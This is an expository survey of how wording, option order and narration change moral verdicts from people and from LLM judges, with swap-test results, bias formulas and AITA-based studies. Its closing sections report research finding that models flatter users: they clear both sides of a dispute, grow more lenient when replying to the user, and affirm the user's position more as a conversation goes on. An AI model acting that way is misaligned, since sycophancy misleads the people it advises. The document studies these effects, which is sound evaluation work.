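A rewording can also change people's answers through a sensible inference and still mislead them. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 1,593 people. In the first, participants read a report that girls do as well as boys at math, or that boys do as well as girls, and then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled. Among people who didn't name those sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard of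 comparison ("girls do as well as boys"), and 35% did when girls were. Among those who did name them, the figures were 51% and 29%. People who scored better on a separate test of this kind of inference were more likely to choose the group used as the standard.

These readers were probably right that the wording hints at what the writer believes. But the report was about equal performance, and the writer's assumptions are poor evidence about ability. Similarly, a labeler who reads "lying to a friend is as bad as lying to a stranger" might infer which lie the writer takes to be the standard example of a bad one, but that is no reason to judge that lie worse.

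### One act under two descriptions

In *Against extensionality*, Bermúdez (2022) makes the more radical argument that someone can rationally value the same act differently under two descriptions, even when they know that both describe the same act.

His moral example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet has no wind and cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his fleet. He also prefers failing his fleet to murdering his daughter. If $o$ is the daughter's death, $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two descriptions of it and $A$ is the alternative, his preferences are

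$$F_1(o) \succ A \succ F_2(o).$$

Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. He argues that reasons depend on how a person describes a situation, so someone who wants to do justice to a complicated choice has to look at it in more than one way and may form these preferences as a result. The nurse who discovers a colleague's medication error might similarly prefer "protecting future patients" to speaking privately, and speaking privately to "informing on a colleague", while knowing that both phrases refer to filing a report.

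One reply is that these are reasons for and against the act, not preferences about the act as a whole. Agamemnon has a reason to obey the goddess and a reason not to kill his daughter, and either would decide the matter if nothing else were at stake. He still has to decide which reason is weightier, and redescribing the act doesn't help him do that. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, objects that Bermúdez pays too little attention to whether the wordings in framing experiments are equivalent. If they aren't, we can't conclude anything about framing or rationality from people's different answers. The disease problem may have this flaw, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400.

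Even if Bermúdez is right, his argument justifies few of the framing effects in moral labels. He points out that people in the classic experiments usually don't notice that the two descriptions match, and tend to revise their answers when told. Unlike Agamemnon, who has both descriptions in mind, a labeler typically sees only one. A labeler who reads only about "protecting future patients" may never have considered the colleague's trust.

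The remedy is to include both considerations in the case. Some labelers will then settle on an answer, and for those who remain torn, the accurate label is "no settled preference". Recording whichever answer they gave to the latest description would hide the conflict that Bermúdez wants people to take seriously.

### Learning from an earlier case

Order effects raise a similar question, because people can learn something from the first case that properly changes their view of the next one. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (Horne and Livengood, 2017) distinguishes updating effects from genuine ordering effects. Updating effects appear in answers people give partway through a series, such as a rating of Switch just after reading Push. If people answer only after reading everything, and their answers still vary with the order, that is a genuine ordering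 effect.

They argue that an updating effect alone is no reason to think a judgment is unreliable. If we distrusted every judgment that depends on what came before, we would also have to distrust perception, memory, testimony and careful reasoning.

This seems right in some moral cases. Horne, Powell and Hummel reported in 2015 that a single counterexample can produce a lasting change in people's moral beliefs. They used Transplant, a dilemma in which a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five others. Suppose someone believes it is always right to save the most lives, reads Transplant and drops the belief. If that person then judges Switch more harshly, the change may well be an improvement.

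This explanation is less convincing for philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, because they probably learned little from a few minutes of reading. One result from the 2012 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman meets Horne and Livengood's stricter definition, namely that order affected whether philosophers later endorsed a general principle, but it is the one that failed to replicate. The evidence for genuine ordering effects among philosophers is therefore weaker than the large shift on Switch suggests. Asking everyone to rate both cases again at the end would be a better test.

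Swapping the options in an ordinary comparison should leave the label unchanged, unless the order is itself a clue, as when the developer always puts the recommended answer first. A labeler reads both options before choosing and so has the same information in either order, which means learning doesn't explain position bias here. Horne and Livengood's argument is more relevant to the order of cases within a long labeling session, where a gradual change in someone's verdicts could be either bias or improvement.

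Reordering the sentences *inside* a case is riskier because it can change the implied order of events. "He apologized and she reported him" suggests a different sequence from "she reported him and he apologized", and reporting someone who has already apologized may be a different act. A program that shuffles sentences to create paraphrases could easily change the facts.

### Better, worse and neither

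Negation seems simpler, because the matching answer follows from logic. There are two kinds of opposites. Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, like "A is better than B" and "A is not better than B". They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false, like "A is better than B" and "A is worse than B", because the options might be equally good or impossible to rank.

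If a labeler strictly prefers A to B, asking which option is worse gives the same verdict as asking which is better, because "A is better than B" means the same as "B is worse than A". The verdicts can differ when the labeler has no preference but has to choose. Suppose someone thinks reporting the error and speaking privately are equally good and breaks ties by picking the first option. If reporting is listed first, this person picks it as the better option when asked which is better and as the worse option when asked which is worse. These answers violate negation invariance, but the person's moral view contains no contradiction.

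A tie also differs from being unable to rank the options, and slightly improving one option can show the difference. Suppose a labeler can't choose between reporting, which serves patient safety, and speaking privately, which respects the colleague's trust. Then suppose the private conversation goes slightly better, for instance because the colleague thanks the nurse afterward. If the options were exactly tied, the labeler should now prefer the private conversation, so a labeler who still can't choose didn't consider them tied.

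The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this second kind of indecision, where the labeler can't rank the options. It can give the two options equal scores, but then any increase in one score makes that option the favorite. A fair negation test needs a "neither" answer in both versions of the question. The dataset should ideally also record whether a labeler who chose "neither" meant "equal" or "can't rank".

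### "Should" and "should not"

Many moral questions concern a single act. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked language models whether they agreed with paired statements of the form "They should do X" and "They should not do X". One example is whether a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment.

As they note, these statements are contraries. Someone who thinks an act is merely permissible, meaning allowed but not required, can reject both. A naive conversion has no place for this view. It counts agreement with "should" as support for the act, and also counts disagreement with "should not" as support. Applied to a respondent who is asked about reporting the medication error, it gives these results:

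| Respondent's view of reporting | Agrees with "should"? | Agrees with "should not"? | Support inferred from "should" | Support inferred from "should not" | Marked as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Consistent |
| Merely permissible | No | No | No | Yes | Inconsistent |
| Forbidden | No | Yes | No | No | Consistent |

Across a group, this mistake can produce a large false effect. Let $o$, $m$ and $f$ be the shares of people who think the act obligatory, merely permissible and forbidden. The "should" question gives a support rate of $o$, while the "should not" question gives $1-f = o+m$, so the two rates differ by $m$. If 30% think reporting obligatory, 50% merely permissible and 20% forbidden, switching from "should" to "should not" raises measured support from 30% to 80%, even though each person's answers are consistent.

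For this reason, Elkins and Chun treat the converted figure as an upper bound on real support, and the gap as an upper bound on instability. They add that the models they tested almost never called an act merely permissible.

Even without a third answer, some patterns are impossible for coherent respondents. None of them would agree both that the nurse should report and that the nurse should not, so their two rates of agreement cannot add up to more than 100%. If the same people answer both questions, and 60% agree with the first statement while 55% agree with the second, at least 15% have contradicted themselves. A total below 100% could come from inconsistency or from people who think reporting is optional.

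Using contradictories would avoid the ambiguity, but this is awkward in English. The contradictory of "they should report it" is "it is not true that they should report it", which people rarely say. They say "I don't think they should report it", which usually means they should not. "Permissible" and "forbidden" are contradictories, but "forbidden" may sound harsher than "not permissible", as in the old survey questions about forbidding and allowing speeches. A safer option is probably one question with three answers: required, allowed but not required, or forbidden.

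More elaborate negations can change other things too. Elkins and Chun compared "They should pursue the goal even if it means they must do X" with "They should not pursue the goal if it means they must do X". This pair also changes the condition and the emphasis on the goal, so they don't attribute differences between the answers to negation alone.

### A change of narrator

Telling a story from another point of view is the hardest case, because it can preserve every stated fact and still change what a reader infers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote everyday disputes in different ways. One version kept the first person and ended with "Am I at fault?", while another called the narrator "the main person". Two reviewers checked 100 of the study's rewritten disputes, including other kinds of edits, and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. But changing the point of view flipped far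 more verdicts than small surface edits did.

The reviewers' check doesn't prove that these flips were errors. "She was rude to me all evening" is a complaint from someone with an interest in the dispute, and a reader may wonder what the narrator left out. "She was rude to the main person all evening" reads more like an established fact. A reader could reasonably trust the first version less and so be less willing to excuse the narrator. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva themselves interpret point of view as a cue that can change the social context a model infers.

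The first-person version also has someone waiting for a reply, which is a good reason to be tactful. A reward model could therefore correctly score a gentle answer higher when the narrator is asking, but the verdict on who was at fault should stay the same.

If the case states that the account is accurate and complete, the reader has less reason to trust one narrator's version more than another's, and a change of verdict is much harder to defend. Without such a statement, a verdict that flips when the narrator changes is a reason to look at the case, but it is too early to call the flip an error.

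Other edits in the same study clearly add evidence, even though the design treats the moral conflict as constant. In one, the narrator admits, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". A past pattern of behavior can affect blame, so a model's verdict need not stay the same when that sentence is added.

### A test for equivalence

Two versions of a moral comparison should get matching verdicts if they pass four checks:

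- They give the reader the same facts, including facts that a reasonable reader would infer.
- They offer the same alternatives.
- They ask about the same evaluative relation, or its exact reverse.
- They leave room for "tie" or "neither".

Small changes to the nurse case can fail any of these.

| Original | Rewording | Same question? |
|---|---|---|
| "report the error" | "file a report about the error" | Yes |
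| "a harmless error" | "an error that could have killed the patient" | No, it adds a fact about the risk |
| "speak to the colleague privately" | "keep the matter quiet" | No, the alternative is now concealment |
| "Which is morally better?" | "Which would you do?" | No, people may not do what they think best |
| "Which is better?" (must pick one) | "Which is worse?" (must pick one) | Only for people with a strict preference |
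| "Which is better, or neither?" | "Which is worse, or neither?" | Yes |

The check on inferred facts requires the most judgment. Developers could show reviewers both versions and ask what each suggests about the people involved, what is normal and what the writer thinks. Reviewers should answer before they see any verdicts, because if they know the verdict changed, they may be tempted to find a difference in meaning that explains it. If they can't agree that two versions are equivalent, developers can label them as separate cases.

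## How often model judges change their choice when the order is swapped

In recent tests, most pairwise judges changed their choice on roughly a fifth to a half of pairs when the two options were swapped. Few of these tests used moral cases, and the rate depends heavily on how close the two options are, so the figures don't transfer directly to moral labels.

### The swap test

Testing a judge on the nurse case takes three steps:

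1. Put reporting on the first line and speaking privately on the second, and ask which is better.
2. Exchange the two options, change nothing else, and ask again.
3. Repeat one of the two versions exactly, to measure the noise floor.

The tester then records which option each answer refers to. A judge that answers "A" in both orders has picked reporting once and speaking privately once, so it has changed its choice.

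In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran this test on four small open-weight models, set to always give their most likely answer. On a sample of 100 pairs, swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model. Repeating the same order changed none, so randomness can't explain those flips.

A judge can choose consistently and still be wrong. The pairs came from JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. When the judges picked the same answer in both orders, they were right only 60% to 69% of the time.

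### Position bias and option-label bias

The ordinary swap changes both an option's position and its tag. If the first line always has the tag A, an option that moves to the second line also becomes B. A judge that always picks the first line and a judge that always picks A will therefore fail in the same way.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, separated the two biases with three kinds of swap. Applied to the nurse case, they look like this:

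| Version | First line | Second line | Choice if the judge always picks the first line | Choice if the judge always picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Report | B. Speak privately | Report | Report |
| Swap the contents | A. Speak privately | B. Report | Speak privately | Speak privately |
| Swap the tags | B. Report | A. Speak privately | Report | Speak privately |
| Swap the whole lines | B. Speak privately | A. Report | Speak privately | Report |

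Swapping only the tags doesn't reveal position bias, because the first line still holds the same option. Swapping whole lines doesn't reveal option-label bias, because each option keeps its tag. Swapping the contents can reveal both biases but doesn't separate their effects.

Two of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested on ambiguous moral scenarios showed opposite patterns. Gemma-2b mostly followed position, making the same choice 88.2% of the time after a tag swap but only 39.6% of the time after a line swap. Llama-2-13b tended to answer B wherever B appeared, so it made the same choice 10.7% of the time after a tag swap and 90.0% of the time after a line swap.

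Replacing the letters A and B with C and D barely changed Gemma-2b's results. Llama-2-13b's figures moved to 46.2% and 60.6%, which suggests that its problem came largely from the letters A and B.

The two biases can also cancel out. In the usual layout, A is on the first line, so a bias toward the second line and a bias toward the letter A favor opposite options. A judge with both biases may therefore pass the contents swap even if both are strong. This may explain why GPT-3.5-turbo, on clear moral cases, was 90.8% consistent after a contents swap but only 46.6% consistent after a tag swap.

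Telling a judge to avoid position bias does not reliably reduce it. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, reports in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that this instruction increased a preference for the second option by more than five percentage points when the options were tagged (A) and (B). It had different effects with other tags.

### The results on moral scenarios

Zhou and colleagues used MoralChoice, a dataset of two-option moral scenarios. In 687 scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as reporting a cheating student rather than assaulting them. In the other 680, neither action is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to die. Average consistency across 12 models was 60.7% in the ambiguous scenarios and 84.8% in the clear ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

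The headline figures are adjusted for bias. If $\tau_s$ is the share of scenarios in which the model makes the same choice after swap $s$, the adjusted score is

$$C = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{s}\tau_s(1-\alpha D_s),$$

where $s$ runs over the three swaps. The correction $D_s$ combines a measure of position bias, $D_{\text{pos}}$, with a measure of option-label bias, $D_{\text{label}}$. Both measures are based on how far the results of the three swaps diverge from each other:

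$$D_{\text{contents}} = D_{\text{pos}}+D_{\text{label}},\quad D_{\text{tags}} = D_{\text{label}}-D_{\text{pos}},\quad D_{\text{lines}} = D_{\text{pos}}-D_{\text{label}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ controls the size of the correction. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.1 by hand. They also tried values from 0.005 to 0.3 and checked how well the scores with A and B matched those with C and D, but there is no theoretical basis for calling any one value correct.

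The formula's signs are also puzzling. Both biases tend to lower consistency after a contents swap, and the formula lowers it further. Position bias inflates consistency after a tag swap, and the formula raises it further. As printed, the adjustment therefore works more like a penalty than an estimate of what the model would choose without bias.

At $\alpha = 0.1$ this makes little difference, since the unadjusted averages are 61.7% and 85.2%. Averaging the three swaps is a bigger problem. A judge that always picks the first line scores 0% on the contents swap, 100% on the tag swap and 0% on the line swap, for an average of 33%.

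The contents swap alone is easier to interpret. On that test, the 12 models made the same choice in 51.6% of ambiguous scenarios and 86.5% of clear ones, so they changed their choice about 48% and 14% of the time. Consistency in the ambiguous scenarios varied widely between models, with Mixtral-8x7B at 87.6% and Llama-2-13b at 18.7%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so Llama-2-13b's score means that the layout determined most of its choices.

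### Stability, consistency and fairness

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies, with 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. The judges compared answers from about 40 models on general questions (MT-Bench) and software development tasks (DevBench). The study uses three measures.

**Repetition stability** is the share of repeats that give the most common answer, averaged over questions. Shi and colleagues took a sample of questions and asked each one three times. With three repeats and two possible answers, a stability score of $S$ means that two identical runs disagree $2(1-S)$ of the time, which is the noise floor.

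**Position consistency**, when the judge can't declare a tie, is the swap-consistency rate, or 1 minus the flip rate.

**Preference fairness** measures whether the flips favor one position. It runs from −1 (always the first) to 1 (always the second), with 0 meaning no overall lean. The formula looks complicated but simplifies for pairs. If $r$ is the number of flips that follow the second position and $p$ the number that follow the first, the raw score is

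$$r\cdot\frac{r}{r+p}-p\cdot\frac{p}{r+p}=r-p.$$

Dividing by the total number of pairs puts it on the −1 to 1 scale.

Here are some of the MT-Bench results, with consistency converted to flip rates and the noise floor estimated from stability:

| Judge | Noise floor | Flip rate | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6% | 18% | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 18% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | about 0% | 24% | −0.12 |
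| Claude 3 Opus | 10% | 30% | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 43% | 0.18 |

All five judges changed their choices at rates well above their noise floor when the order was swapped. GPT-4's row also shows why a fairness score near zero can mislead. GPT-4 chose whichever option came second in about 10% of cases and whichever came first in 8%, so the flips nearly canceled out in the average but still affected 18% of individual labels.

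A judge's position bias can also change with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost none on MT-Bench but clearly favored the second answer on DevBench (0.22), while GPT-4 favored the first (−0.13). Testing a judge on general questions therefore doesn't show which position it will favor on moral ones.

This may help explain why Soumik, in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, found position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges but much larger biases toward particular writing styles. If the 0.04 figure measures a net preference for one position, the judges could still change many of their choices when the order is swapped, as long as the changes in each direction roughly cancel out.

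### Results from 2026

Newer models still often change their choice when the order is swapped. In April 2026, Lech Mazur released a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same short story. Among pairs where a judge picked a winner in both orders, the median judge changed its choice in 45%. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66%. On average, the models picked the story shown first 63% of the time.

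According to *Ingest* (2026), a set of notes on Mazur's repository, the benchmark covers 27 judges and 193 story pairs. In each pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made the same requested edit to a story, so the two versions were often nearly identical, which makes the test unusually hard. The stories were not moral cases, and the judges predate the leading models of late 2026. The 45% therefore describes this April test rather than model judges in general.

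Mazur's judges could also declare a tie, which makes the flip rate harder to interpret. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but it picked a winner in both orders on only 55% of pairs. DeepSeek V3.2 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro also had low flip rates, and they picked a winner more often.

Judges also flip often when the options are less alike than Mazur's stories. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare different models' summaries of 200 news articles, after making the summaries similar in length. When the judges had to pick a winner, flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%.

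The direction of the bias still varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 position-biased comparisons of summaries for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model picked the summary shown second in both orders in 794 of them, and the one shown first in both orders in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 position-biased comparisons and a much weaker preference for one position over the other.

### Why near-ties flip most

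Suppose a judge scores option A above option B by a gap $g$, then adds a bonus $b$ to whichever comes first. A's total lead is $g+b$ when A comes first and $g-b$ when B does. If the judge always picks the higher total, it flips exactly when

$$|g|<|b|.$$

As with people's verdicts, close calls are the easiest to overturn, so a judge's flip rate depends on both its bias and the cases it sees. If the position bonus is 1 and the score gaps are spread evenly between −4 and 4, 25% of pairs flip. With the same bonus and gaps spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, 67% flip. This may partly explain why Mazur's near-identical stories produced such high rates.

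*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) measured position bias in five models while varying how hard the choice was. In the easiest version, the models chose between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, with a passage that contained the correct answer. The next version removed the passage, and the hardest replaced both answers with irrelevant ones, leaving no good reason to choose either. Position bias was almost absent with the passage and grew sharply as the choice became more uncertain.

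Shi and colleagues found that judges were also more consistent when one model's answers were clearly better than another's, but the way they measured this gap in quality partly guarantees the result. They used the distance of a model's win rate from 50%, counting each flip as half a win for each side. If a share $f$ of the pairs flip, the win rate can't be more than $(1-f)/2$ from 50%. A model can therefore be 40 points away only if at most 20% of its comparisons flip. Labruna and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because they set the difficulty before asking for any verdicts.

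Zarei and colleagues found that pairs on which a judge flipped were only negligibly more similar in text and structure than pairs on which it didn't (average text similarity was 0.876 against 0.868). This seems to be only weak evidence against the near-tie explanation, because all the summaries were quite similar and text similarity is a poor measure of how close two options are in quality. For example, "I report it" and "I don't report it" use almost the same words, but the moral difference can be large. A judge may also find reporting and speaking privately almost equally good, even though they sound very different.

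The result still means that developers have to run the swap test to find the risky moral cases, because they can't find them by looking for options with similar wording.

Moral dilemmas are often designed to be nearly tied, so swapping the order of the options should change a model's choice more often in dilemmas than in ordinary moral questions. The MoralChoice results fit this. But a dilemma that divides people isn't necessarily close for a given model. Gemini-1.0-pro and Mixtral-8x7B were more than 85% consistent even in the ambiguous scenarios, though their choices could still be wrong.

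A model's confidence is a poor substitute for a swap test. Zhou and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's average confidence and its consistency. Gemma-2b, for example, was highly confident even though it mostly followed position. In the formula, the bonus adds to the winner's lead, so it can make the judge both wrong and more confident.

If a developer asks a judge about each contested case only once, in random order, many of the labels will be close to random. Dropping every case where the judge's choice changes with the order avoids this, but leaves mostly cases that were already easy for the judge.

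### What happens inside the model

The order effect comes partly from how language models process text. Nearly all of them use causal attention, which lets each word draw only on earlier words, so a model can use the first option when processing the second but not the reverse. Models also use position embeddings, which encode where each word appears. Letting the two options attend to each other and ignoring their order in the prompt can remove the effect without retraining the model.

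The layout of the prompt seems to partly explain why one judge prefers the first option and another the second. When Zarei and colleagues put the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. With the article after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. This suggests that, for moral cases, moving the case description from above the options to below them could reverse the bias.

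Shaik and colleagues found that a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) can help predict whether its verdict will flip when the order is swapped. They trained a simple classifier on activations recorded just before the model gave its verdict in one order. Given one pair of answers whose verdict flipped and one whose verdict didn't, the classifier rated the first as more likely to flip 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. It did better than a prediction based on the judge's stated confidence, its answer probabilities, the lengths of the answers and its initial choice.

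The classifier also worked on MT-Bench without retraining. Developers could use it to decide which cases to give the judge in both orders, but this result doesn't show that the signal the classifier detects causes the flips.

### When a flip means indifference

A forced-choice swap test can't distinguish a judge that has no preference and breaks ties by position from a judge that has a preference but is swayed by position, because both give the same pair of answers.

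Allowing the judge to answer "equal" helps. In the nurse case, the main patterns are:

| Reporting listed first | Reporting listed second | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Report | A preference for reporting |
| Equal | Equal | Indifference |
| Report | Equal | A weak preference, a weak pull toward the first option, or both |
| Report | Speak privately | Position bias, even with a way to avoid choosing |

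Each order still has to be run more than once, because noise could produce either of the last two rows. A large set of cases also helps separate guessing from bias. If reversals favor the first and second positions equally often, and the judge's choices also vary when the same order is repeated, the judge may be guessing. If nearly all the reversals favor one position, the judge has a position bias, though the bias may affect its choice only when the options are close.

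Letting a judge answer "equal" doesn't always make its choices more consistent when the order is swapped. For GPT-5-mini, with the article first, Zarei and colleagues found that the option cut reversals from 27% of pairs to 13%. But in another 26% of pairs, the model answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other, so total disagreement rose to 39%. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "equal", yet its reversals rose from 53% to 70% when the option was available, so a judge may have no preference even if it never answers "equal".

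Offering "equal" as an answer worked better when the judges had to give more analysis before the verdict. Zarei and colleagues had them write about each summary, then compare the two on one criterion at a time, such as fluency. Depending on the judge and layout, 51% to 67% of comparisons became stable ties, and only 2% to 10% were still reversals. This suggests that the judges had no real preference in many of the comparisons where they had been forced to choose. However, the criteria were narrower than the original question about overall quality, and nobody checked whether people would also call those pairs equal.

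Improving one option can help distinguish a tie from an inability to rank, and it can also help explain why a judge's choice depends on order. If the judge always picks whichever response to the medication error comes first, the tester could add that the colleague has already reported the error, which removes much of the case for reporting. If speaking privately now wins in both orders, the original options were probably close. If the judge rates speaking privately much higher when it assesses each option alone, but still picks reporting whenever reporting comes first, position is overriding a real preference.

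## How narration and wording change model verdicts and reward scores

Small edits to a moral case rarely change a model's verdict, but changing how the story is told or the required answer format does so much more often. Reward models trained on labels from model judges can pick up these effects, and their scores also depend on wording in other ways.

### Eleven versions of each dispute

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 disputes posted to the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole in early 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 new versions of each. Three had surface edits, such as an added remark about the weather, two changed the narration, and six added a persuasive remark. Four other models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten disputes. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed.

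| Model | Noise floor | Flips after surface edits | Flips after new narration | Flips after persuasive remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Surface edits seem to have a small real effect, even though they look like noise on average. They flipped the verdicts of GPT-4.1, the steadiest model, at nearly twice its noise floor, and noise may hide the effect in the other models.

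The two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewrites both passed 94 of them overall, but one saw unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. They agreed about unintended changes in 75 of the 100, so they flagged only one rewrite in common and 26 between them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the disagreements as minor, such as a shift in tone, but a shift in tone could change a close verdict.

### What changed along with the narrator

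The 24.3% figure combines the effects of several changes. The new narrations also removed all references to Reddit, and the models judged them with different labels. For the original posts, the models used the forum's own codes, such as YTA ("You're the Asshole"), and for the rewrites they chose from labels such as "at fault". People can be at fault without being assholes, so the models may not have been answering the same moral question in both cases.

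One of the two new narrations kept the first-person narrator but still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Much of the apparent effect of narration may therefore come from the forum language and the labels. The two new versions must have disagreed with each other on at least 6% of verdicts, and possibly many more. Using the same question and labels for every version would give a cleaner estimate of the narrator's effect.

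### Which verdicts moved

Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, with 8.9% flipping across all the rewrites, compared with 50.6% of verdicts that blamed everyone. The paper gives two figures for verdicts that blamed no one, 54.0% and 30.2%, both far above 8.9%. New narration tended to move verdicts from blaming one side toward blaming everyone or no one.

Many flips would disappear if the label recorded only whether the narrator was to blame. For example, a verdict that changes from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is at fault" still does not blame the narrator. Only 58% of flips would change this simpler label, so its flip rate across all the rewrites would be about 7%, down from 12.4%. The share of flips that would change it ranged from 28% for GPT-4.1 to 78% for Qwen.

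Repeating the original question helps to find cases whose verdicts may flip after a rewrite. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models about 200 disputes 15 times each and measured the spread of verdicts from 0 (always the same) to 1 (evenly split among the five possible verdicts). At a spread of 0.05, the predicted chance of a flip after a rewrite was 15% to 25%, depending on the model. At 0.4, it was 35% to 55%. A developer could use repeats to decide which cases to reword first, but testing only those with a high spread would miss many verdicts that flip.

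### Why persuasive remarks are different

In one dispute, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one when he ended by asking whether he was the asshole. After Gemini replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

This effect was small across the whole dataset, where claims of innocence raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Saying that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised it by 4.3 points.

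These remarks can be evidence, just as an admission of past behavior can, so the flips don't show a failure of framing invariance. Friends who criticize the narrator may know things that the post leaves out. Even adding a claim of innocence can change the facts of the case, because Gemini was told to remove anything that contradicted the claim. In one dispute, it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", an expression of remorse that can reasonably affect blame. A model may still give such remarks too much weight, but we can't tell from a flip rate without some standard for how much weight they deserve.

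### The form of the answer

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the dispute text fixed and changed only the instructions. The models gave their verdict before the explanation, gave it after the explanation, or received the instructions in a separate system message. On unedited disputes, verdicts under any two of these formats differed 22.5% to 28.0% of the time. On the full test sample of 1,200 texts, which included rewrites, verdicts matched across formats 67.6% of the time.

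The paper concludes that format matters more than any other factor, but the samples aren't comparable. The format test used equal numbers of texts for each of four verdicts, so GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one in half of them, and those verdicts flip most often. In the full dataset, 55.6% of verdicts blamed only the other party. Changing the format would probably flip fewer verdicts on an ordinary set of disputes.

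Letting a model reason at length before answering made its verdicts only slightly more consistent across the three formats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three on 67.8% of texts without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek V3 did so on 58.6% of texts, and R1, its reasoning version, on 61.3%.

The models were much more lenient when they received only the dispute, with no instructions. The share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The size of this drop is uncertain because another model sorted the free-form answers into categories, and it matched each human reader only about half the time. It did much better at judging whether an answer blamed the narrator at all.

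*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports a similar shift in seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models replied to the user instead of evaluating the same conduct independently, all seven changed their verdicts from "at fault" to "not at fault" more often than the reverse. A developer who takes moral labels from chat replies would therefore get more lenient labels than one who asks the same model for an independent evaluation.

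### Reassuring both sides

A lenient verdict may be correct, but two lenient verdicts can contradict each other. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested for this with 1,591 Reddit disputes in which the forum had sided with the poster. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. The models being tested then read both versions separately and could answer only YTA or NTA ("Not the Asshole"). The score is the share of pairs in which a model answered NTA both times:

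$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{m(p_i)=\text{NTA}\}\cdot\mathbf{1}\{m(p'_i)=\text{NTA}\},$$

where $m(p_i)$ is the model's verdict on the original story and $m(p'_i)$ its verdict on the flipped one.

Across 11 models, the rate of telling both people in a conflict that they were not at fault was 48%, compared with 25% for random answers. In one pair, a parent and daughter had argued, and the parent had called her "young and stupid". GPT-4o told both of them that they were not at fault, while Gemini sided with the daughter both times.

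Because the person under judgment is always the narrator, the score could reflect either a bias toward the narrator or a general reluctance to call anyone an asshole. Asking about the other person in each story would help, because a model that favors narrators would blame that person and a model that is lenient with everyone would not. The two-answer format also means that a model that finds neither person at fault has to answer NTA twice, though the forum had blamed one side in these disputes.

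The rewrites may also inflate the score. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the flipped stories had lost important details. If GPT-4o leaves out the worst thing the narrator did, a model can reasonably clear both narrators. Keeping only the faithful rewrites cut the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but the rate remained substantial. This was a five-week course project, so the exact figure may not be reliable. Wang also found a lower rate for DeepSeek R1 (49%) than for V3 (66%), so reasoning may do more to prevent contradictory reassurance than to make verdicts stable across answer formats.

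A binary label can also hide caveats in a model's verdict. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) quotes a Gemini verdict of NTA with a "tiny 'soft YTA' warning". A dataset of binary labels would record this the same way as an unqualified NTA.

The user's side in a conflict seems to affect a model's answer more than the grammar of the question does. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) reports this for romantic advice from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between the two sides was modest in the first reply and grew in later replies. Both models also became more likely to affirm the user's moral position as the conversation went on, though the increase was much smaller for Gemini. Tests that stop after one reply can therefore understate these effects.

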